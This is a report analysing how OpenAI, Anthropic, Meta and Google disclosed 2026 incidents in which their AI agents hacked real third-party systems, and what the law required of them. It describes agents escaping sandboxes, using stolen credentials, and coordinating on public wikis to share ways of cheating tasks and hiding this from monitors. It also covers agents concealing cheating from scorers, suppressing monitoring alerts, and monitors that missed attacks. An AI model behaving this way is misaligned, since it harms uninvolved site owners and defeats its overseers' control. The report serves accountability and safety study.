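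The admission is easy to miss on page 7 of the report, where it appears under a heading about agents communicating with one another. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post of the same day has entries for May 12 and May 26 but doesn't mention Hugging Face until its July 10 entry.

Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. This is plausible, because OpenAI might have restrained its agents. Hugging Face might also have checked how its servers handled uploaded files if it had known in May that someone was sending it strange files from hijacked accounts. In July, the agents got in through flaws in that process. But nobody has shown that the May files would have revealed those flaws.

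### Two tests run by other organisations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a different incident on August 4. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times on simulated networks with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

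OpenAI (2026) described two incidents involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol in a post the same day. In one, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, tried to get around account restrictions, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

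AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so the model did not escape. AISI had also switched off the filters and had not told the agents what else they could or couldn't do online. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on August 3 and published the next day, after warning GitHub, where agents had been active.

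AISI's test began on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards reduced, had helped to break into Hugging Face. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI's announcement was an obvious occasion to do so. OpenAI could also have raised the matter with its outside testers, but it did not promise to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in their tests until August 4.

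The second case came from Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test, and then found and used credentials to operate it.

This is easier to excuse than the July attack, in which many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The website's owner still suffered a real break-in. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI published its account six days later without naming the site or the model or saying when the test took place. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered both cases as disclosures by the testers.

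OpenAI added a note that the two cases were separate from the Hugging Face incident. That is convincing, because other organisations ran these tests in their own environments and nothing ties either one to the agents in July. The similarities are more general, in that all three cases involved a hacking task, a capable model and reduced safeguards.

### Agents on other people's websites

The next disclosure came on September 4, when the Nightingale Collective, a group outside OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months exchanging messages on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Moderators had deleted pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from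 the wiki's edit history.

Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that these agents had permission to use the web and seem to have been working on a test of web research. They used the wiki to share ways of cheating on their tasks and hiding it from human monitors. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses viewed the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the inference fits what unnamed employees told Reuters about having known for weeks.

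OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says the company had not disclosed it earlier because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI distinguished between security incidents and cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI disclosed the July attack the following day as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and third parties, but classed the wiki incident as misalignment.

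Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that other researchers looking for more traces had found at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached by September 9. A day later, Reuters gave a lower count of at least 10 in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Agents made close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

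The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had also collected exposed access keys and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The data was public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. But the agents left one user's key in a Vanderbilt University web log that anyone could read. That could have caused trouble for the user, who had no connection with OpenAI.

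In at least one case, OpenAI learned about its agents' conduct from outsiders. Two people told Reuters that its employees realised its AI was behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective found it. OpenAI may therefore leave an incident out of a statement because it doesn't know about it.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says these were the first reports under the new framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

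Reuters had published its story about the May probing earlier that day. CNA carried it as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) about twelve hours before Axios reported on the framework. The story probably didn't prompt the framework, since OpenAI had promised one on September 5 in response to the wiki reports.

### The "few accounts" of July 28

None of these incidents clearly explains the "few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" that OpenAI mentioned in parentheses on July 28.

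| Incident | Found by | Made public | Could it be the "few accounts"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Hugging Face tokens, May 13 and 26 | OpenAI | August 26 | Possibly |
| Probing of Hugging Face, May 13 | Wiedermann-Moeller | September 16 | Unlikely |
| AISI's test, July 25–28 | AISI | August 4 | No |
| Irregular's test | Irregular | August 4 | No |
| German wiki, from May | Nightingale Collective, and probably OpenAI earlier | September 4 | Unlikely |
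| FBI statistics site | DeGraff | September 9 | Possibly |

The AISI and Irregular cases can be ruled out because OpenAI learned of both after July 28. The wiki is a poor fit because anyone could edit it without using a stranger's credentials.

The May tokens fit better, but OpenAI wrote on July 28 about "other publicly-available services", which seems to exclude Hugging Face. The May 13 agent was also in a training run, not an evaluation. The FBI keys match the description of exposed credentials on another service, though nothing shows that OpenAI knew about them in July. The "few accounts" may well belong to a different incident.

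### Where one incident ends

OpenAI has a reasonable case for separating May from July. The agents had different tasks. Those that used Hugging Face tokens in May did so through internet access OpenAI had given them, while the July agents had broken out of a sandbox. Nobody has found that the July agents used credentials or files left over from the May activity on Hugging Face. Wiedermann-Moeller and the other researchers also looked for a link to the July attack and found no evidence of one.

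Limiting an investigation's scope is also practical, because investigators would otherwise have to review every test the company has ever run before publishing anything. AISI limited its own investigation to a single evaluation and began auditing past evaluations separately. If OpenAI had waited in July until it understood everything its agents had done since the spring, Hugging Face's users would have spent weeks not knowing who the intruder was.

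OpenAI wrote that it had "no evidence" connecting the May 26 activity to the incident Hugging Face disclosed, and described the activity as part of an unrelated research workload. The case against this position is that events can be connected by a shared cause as well as by the steps of an attack, and OpenAI's own report describes such a cause. The agent that used a token on May 13 came from the same training experiment as the agent that had left the first request on the message board a day earlier, and both were trying to get the same file. OpenAI includes that board in the history of the July attack, and the agents that rebuilt the board in July had trained while the original was available.

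*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, including training and design choices that make agents more likely to misbehave. By that standard, an account of the July events that omits those in May is missing part of the explanation. The agents also behaved similarly in both months, finding exposed tokens on the internet and using them to look on Hugging Face for material related to their tasks.

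OpenAI has not applied its boundary around the incident very consistently either. Its August report includes the July 19 intrusion into its own systems "to provide a more complete account", although OpenAI also treats that intrusion as separate. The May tokens appear under the heading "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident". These were good decisions, but they show that in July OpenAI could have mentioned related activity without calling it part of the same incident. No outsider has checked the boundary against OpenAI's records, because METR's review covered nothing before June 26.

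Even if the May and July incidents are separate, OpenAI had something to disclose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. Using a stranger's token to enter a company's platform meets that definition regardless of what happened two months later. It also seems to meet OpenAI's own test for a security incident, since it affected the security of third parties. OpenAI can more easily defend excluding the wiki from that category than excluding the hijacked accounts.

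The evidence so far favours treating the May activity and the July attack as two incidents with a partly shared cause. If so, the July 21 statement described the attack fairly but omitted what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in May. The omission mattered most to Hugging Face, which was reconstructing the intrusion that week and could have searched its records back to May. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have told Hugging Face then, because the August report doesn't include the date staff discovered the May activity.

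## How Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into third parties' systems in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. Meta confirmed one on August 5, after the technology news site The Information reported it. Google confirmed on September 18, after a Wall Street Journal story, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems. All of these incidents happened during hacking tests run with Irregular, the testing company whose mistake had also put OpenAI's models online in a separate case.

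| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | January 2026 for one incident, April or later for three | Not disclosed | May 2026 |
| How the company found out | Searched its own test records | Irregular told it | Irregular told it |
| Who made it public first | Anthropic | The Information | The Wall Street Journal |
| Time from finding out to publication | Six days for three incidents, less than six weeks for the fourth | About a week | About seven weeks |
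| Later growth | From three incidents to four | None reported | None reported |

### What set off the searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the company's review of old test runs as a response to OpenAI's July 21 statement. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) repeated that OpenAI's disclosure had "prompted our investigation in July". Staff began the review on July 23 and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By July 24 they had found three incidents, and on July 27 they notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations.

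Meta and Google did not claim to have searched their own logs. Meta said Irregular had notified it (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google heard about the incidents at the end of July, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the company had notified "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

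OpenAI's disclosure probably still reached other developers indirectly. According to Anthropic, the testing company Irregular did not know that its test machines were online until Anthropic discovered it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's own review, which found a few cases of models attacking real systems. Irregular then called the developers, including OpenAI on July 29, two days after Anthropic had called Irregular. So OpenAI seems to have learned of another break-in by its own models partly because it had published the first one.

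OpenAI's July 21 statement gave little technical detail, but Anthropic only needed to know that models in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet and attacked someone. OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models had used a connection that somebody had left open.

### How Anthropic's account changed

On September 9, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. In January, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents to find the relevant ones, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing files for a planned outside review by METR.

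Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Like OpenAI's wording on July 28, that phrase does not rule out less severe incidents.

The reported damage grew too. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a graphic in the September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew in July about the deletions.

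Anthropic's explanation changed the most. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline and so "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

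For the September assessment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through that attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that all the models had been reckless to some degree. The company also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of what they believed.

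In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that model, it kept attacking in most runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic's account also widened, to include more cases and more damage. Like OpenAI, the company came to a less flattering view of its models' motives. Both companies had published a confident explanation of what their models were thinking within days of finding the problem.

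But the two companies' disclosures widened for different reasons. On July 21, OpenAI knew about the account at Organization 1 and the July 5 takeover of its package service, but mentioned neither. Anthropic could not have disclosed its fourth incident in July because it hadn't found it yet. In the first paragraph of its September post, Anthropic said that the earlier search had missed something, and it explained how. The next day it added a dated note correcting two details. OpenAI's August report contains similar changes, but readers have to compare documents to find them.

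Anthropic was less careful when it compared itself with OpenAI. At the end of the July post, it listed several differences between the cases, beginning with its own "proactive review", though it had just explained that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. It added that the affected organisations had not detected the activity. That hardly makes a break-in milder, and Anthropic had written earlier in the post that it had reached only two of the three organisations.

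Still, Anthropic published within six days, and no victim or newspaper is known to have been pressing it to do so. Irregular and at least two victims already knew, so the story might have come out anyway, as Meta's and Google's did.

### Confirmations from Meta and Google

The Information's sources said that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into an unnamed company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in and blamed Irregular's misconfiguration. In the statement Gold quotes, Meta acknowledged that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability" but did not mention the changes. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

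Meta was replying to a story that was already out, but much of the coverage treated its reply as a disclosure. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) further confuses the order of events by dating The Information's report to Thursday, August 6, a day after Meta had confirmed it.

Meta also described its model's behaviour as similar to "previously-reported instances with other companies". The comparison is fair for Anthropic's cases but misleading if readers think of Hugging Face. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished, as Meta had not, between a connection left open by mistake and a model that exploited a flaw to get out.

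On August 7, Mercer (2026) reported in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* that Irregular would not say whether other developers had been affected. By then Google had known for about a week that it was affected, but it did not confirm this until the Wall Street Journal reported it six weeks later.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had not gone public because "the model acted appropriately". *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies. It guessed passwords until it got into one system and entered the other two with login details it found in a public repository, but stopped each time it identified its target as a real company. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported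 that, according to Adkins, Google had made sure all three companies knew.

Google has a reasonable argument for keeping quiet, because the victims had been warned, Irregular had fixed the fault, and Anthropic had publicly described it on July 30. TechSpot says in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google kept quiet "for months", which is true only when counting from May, before Google knew of the incident.

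Adkins gave a weaker reason than she could have. A model that guesses its way into a company's system has already gained unauthorised access, whatever it does next. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own, but Anthropic disclosed that case with the others, then reran the model and found that it usually did not stop. Adkins mentions no such test of Gemini, so her claim that it "acted appropriately" rests on three good outcomes. The model's behaviour also matters mainly to people who study models, whereas anyone working out how many developers' tests had leaked onto the internet needed to know that Google's had.

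In August, The Record asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch. None of the four responded.

### How far the cases compare

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved an environment from the same testing company, Irregular, so they are closer to one comparison than three. Irregular told the Israeli news site CTech that models from different developers had targeted the same real domain, which shared its name with a fictional company in the test. The site also lacked several common protections. Some of the developers' victims may therefore be the same organisation, and adding up the published figures could count it more than once.

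If Irregular's fault is treated as a single incident, its disclosure also widened over time. The public learned of Anthropic's cases on July 30, OpenAI's on August 4, Meta's on August 5 and Google's on September 18. No developer was responsible for the full list of cases, and Irregular, which presumably had it, didn't publish it.

It isn't clear who was responsible for the open connection. Anthropic called it both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", and the second word implies more evenly shared blame. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor.

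The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger than Anthropic's incidents, with hundreds of agents working together, while in Anthropic's incidents each copy of a model worked alone. OpenAI had more to investigate and explain, so its account would probably have grown more than the other companies' accounts even if OpenAI had been equally candid.

OpenAI noticed its incident sooner than Google or Anthropic noticed theirs. It took twelve days after the July escape to link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, while Google learned of its May break-ins after about two months and Anthropic found its January incident after about seven. But OpenAI had help, because the victim had caught the intruders and said so publicly. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice their models'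 behaviour.

Incident counts are the least reliable basis for comparison, since a developer that searches harder will find more. Anthropic counts the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 separately from the four incidents it found by searching 481 million transcripts. Neither Meta nor Google has given a comparable figure for its own records. Their lower counts could mean they had fewer incidents or searched less, and a developer whose incidents never leaked would not appear in the comparison.

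### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating the four incidents than OpenAI did in July. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information.

In a 186-page risk report in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's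 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public evidence about the monitoring was already mixed. In September, Anthropic had tested one part of the monitoring described in the risk report, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on three of its own incidents. Because of Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor treated everything as simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the attack. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Those published results gave readers reason to doubt the monitoring, and METR's review indicates that the doubts should be larger, though only METR and Anthropic can judge by how much.

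METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. Readers could therefore check METR's reasoning against roughly the same evidence METR had used. In October, they had to take METR's word for the missing examples, though it did tell them which way those examples pointed.

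Even when a company gives reviewers confidential material, it can share only what it has found. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had broken into real systems two months earlier, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

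## What the law required and what Congress and regulators asked for

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, California and the European Union required AI developers to report certain safety incidents to a government office, but each law defined those incidents mostly by deaths, injuries or other serious harm. New York's similar law was not yet in force. Over the following months, members of Congress and several regulators asked OpenAI for much more than these laws required. In November, California sued the company, partly over how little it had handed over.

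### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that OpenAI's recent models presumably exceed.

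Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or injury | No. There were no known injuries. |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true | No. The agents' conduct fits, but the harm was far too small. |
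| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries. |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both of these, but Hugging Face has reported nothing close to $1 billion of damage, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

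Only the fourth category leaves much room for argument. METR found that the agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer and tampered with some records on a small scale. That is deception, but OpenAI could argue that a test scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring".

The law's exception for tests appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests meant to bring out deception of the developer, while ExploitGym is meant to bring out hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

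The last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. An intruder with the agents' administrator-level access to Hugging Face could have done enormous damage. But the agents' actions were mostly aimed at passing a test, and a regulator would have to explain how their deception made 50 casualties or a $1 billion loss more likely.

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was clearly right about the first three categories. METR's evidence of concealment, which bears on the fourth, was not published until 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.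 That is true, but it doesn't address the deception.

If the attack qualified as a critical safety incident, the most natural deadline was August 4, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued for a later date, because the 15 days start when a developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI may not have known about the deception in July.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Developers submit reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year, the first due on January 1, 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

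The state would also have learned fairly little from a report. The reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. So even if OpenAI had had to report in early August, SB 53 would not have required it to tell the state afterwards about the warning signs in May.

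SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's claim in July that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" might raise a question under this rule, but California would first have to show that the claim was about catastrophic risk or the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

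A later discovery fits the fourth category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. California would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk, and the confidentiality rules would keep any report OpenAI made secret.

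OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That deadline is much shorter than California's, but the act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so OpenAI had no duty under it in July.

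The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Had the law applied, and had OpenAI made that determination on July 20, its report would have been due on July 23. But the period doesn't start if the developer doesn't think the incident qualifies, and OpenAI could have disputed the classification in New York for much the same reasons as in California.

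New York also reduced the penalties before the law took effect. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and the cap for repeat violations dropped from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act had applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

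The July attack fits these categories poorly. There were no known injuries and no sign of irreversible disruption. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which was expensive but is hard to call serious harm to property. The best argument for including the attack would probably be that it infringed fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data, but the agents seem to have opened very little personal data.

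The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms to health, rights, property or the environment. The code mentions cyberattacks under the five-day deadline, so if the July attack fell under that deadline, OpenAI's first report was due by July 25.

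The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and nearly all the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so a duty to report would have depended mainly on the small share of agents that used it. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

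### Breach-notification law

Many people would expect ordinary data-breach law to cover a case like this. It does, but it mainly puts duties on Hugging Face.

California's breach-notification statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, requires a business that owns or licenses computerised personal information to tell the people concerned if an unauthorised person acquires it. A business that only stores the data for someone else must tell the owner. The EU's data protection law follows the same pattern, and generally gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to inform a regulator.

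This usually makes sense, because the company that holds the data knows whose it is and how to reach them, while the intruder is normally a criminal who won't notify anyone. Legislators had little reason to consider an intruder that was software from a well-known company with a legal department and a complete record of what the software had taken.

Hugging Face may not have owed anyone a notice either. These laws cover personal information, and the only customer content the agents are known to have opened was a handful of benchmark-related datasets. The agents also collected users' credentials, but these were already exposed on the internet, so they didn't come from the break-in at Hugging Face.

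The gap is more serious for the smaller victims. If the customer account at Organization 1 had held other people's personal records, the customer might have had to warn those people, but couldn't have done so without knowing that agents had been in the account. OpenAI knew, but breach-notification law didn't clearly require it to pass the information on. OpenAI wrote in July that it was notifying the service owners directly, apparently by choice.

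### Questions from Congress

The first of two letters from the House of Representatives came on July 31 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, signed it. They requested a briefing but set no deadline. They were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also wanted to discuss how safety filters had hampered Hugging Face's investigators and how to make developers' testing more transparent.

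Ogles and Ramirez's letter cites the Reuters story on the late discovery and OpenAI's three-day-old update about the four other accounts. They wrote that OpenAI's security team "eventually" discovered the activity. This was more accurate than OpenAI's own statement, which left out the delay. They asked for a briefing, not written answers, so OpenAI could have met their request without telling the public anything new.

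Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues wrote a second, much more demanding letter on August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). It contained 23 numbered questions, many in several parts. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to release its logs publicly and to answer by August 24.

OpenAI published its technical report two days after that deadline. The report and OpenAI's other public statements answer some of the questions, but not the ones about the full extent of the problem.

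| What Casar and his colleagues asked | What the public has learned |
|---|---|
| When OpenAI learned of the attack, and whether Hugging Face detected it first | OpenAI had an alert on July 19 and made the connection on July 20. Hugging Face detected the attack first. |
| When OpenAI first knew that its models could get round sandboxes | A team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around May 26. |
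| What the "few accounts" in other tests were, and which services hosted them | No clear answer |
| How often agents had overstepped their limits in the past year, and how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed | No full count |
| The exact task prompt and the agents' reasoning | OpenAI has not published the prompt. It has published selected quotations from the agents. |
| What rules governed telling victims and authorities, and whether OpenAI followed them | OpenAI promised new procedures in August but did not describe the old rules in detail. |

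Casar's letter also asked what information OpenAI had shared with law enforcement, other developers or government agencies. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That is the closest public answer, but it doesn't include the names of the agencies or the dates.

The question about the "few accounts" is the most pointed, because OpenAI had mentioned those accounts itself without explaining anything about them. Another question in the letter was whether OpenAI believed it had found every unauthorised action by these models and, if not, what prevented a complete accounting. A truthful "no" would have been useful, because within six weeks outsiders had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and probed Hugging Face in May.

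The letter also shows that OpenAI's disclosures had spread unevenly. Five days after the Black Hat talk, Casar and his colleagues were still asking about "the agent" and relying on Reuters for the fact that agents left notes. They might have asked better questions about the message board if OpenAI had published its talk in writing.

Neither letter was a subpoena, so OpenAI could decide how much to answer. Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

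### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI's first statement. The bill would require certain companies to be able to shut down their technology. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

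The bill would also require these companies to report incidents, and its definition of a covered incident seems to fit what happened in July better than California's does. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that covered incidents include a "loss-of-control event" as well as unintended conduct that causes a certain amount of harm. If a loss of control counts without any injury, an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed would probably qualify.

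A draft of the bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which suggests that the bill was not a response to the attack. In late June, Moran had also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The attack drew attention to both proposals.

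Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, after the attack had ended and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. The bill was only a proposal, so it created no duty to report the July events.

### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general moved sooner than federal regulators. In early August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 others asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them responsibly. They also wanted records of any earlier case in which an OpenAI agent had broken into a system, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. At the time, OpenAI had not yet disclosed that its agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

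Alabama, one of the 15, followed with its subpoena on August 24. The state Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the attack a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach". "Massive" fits the number of agents involved, but not the amount of personal data they are known to have taken.

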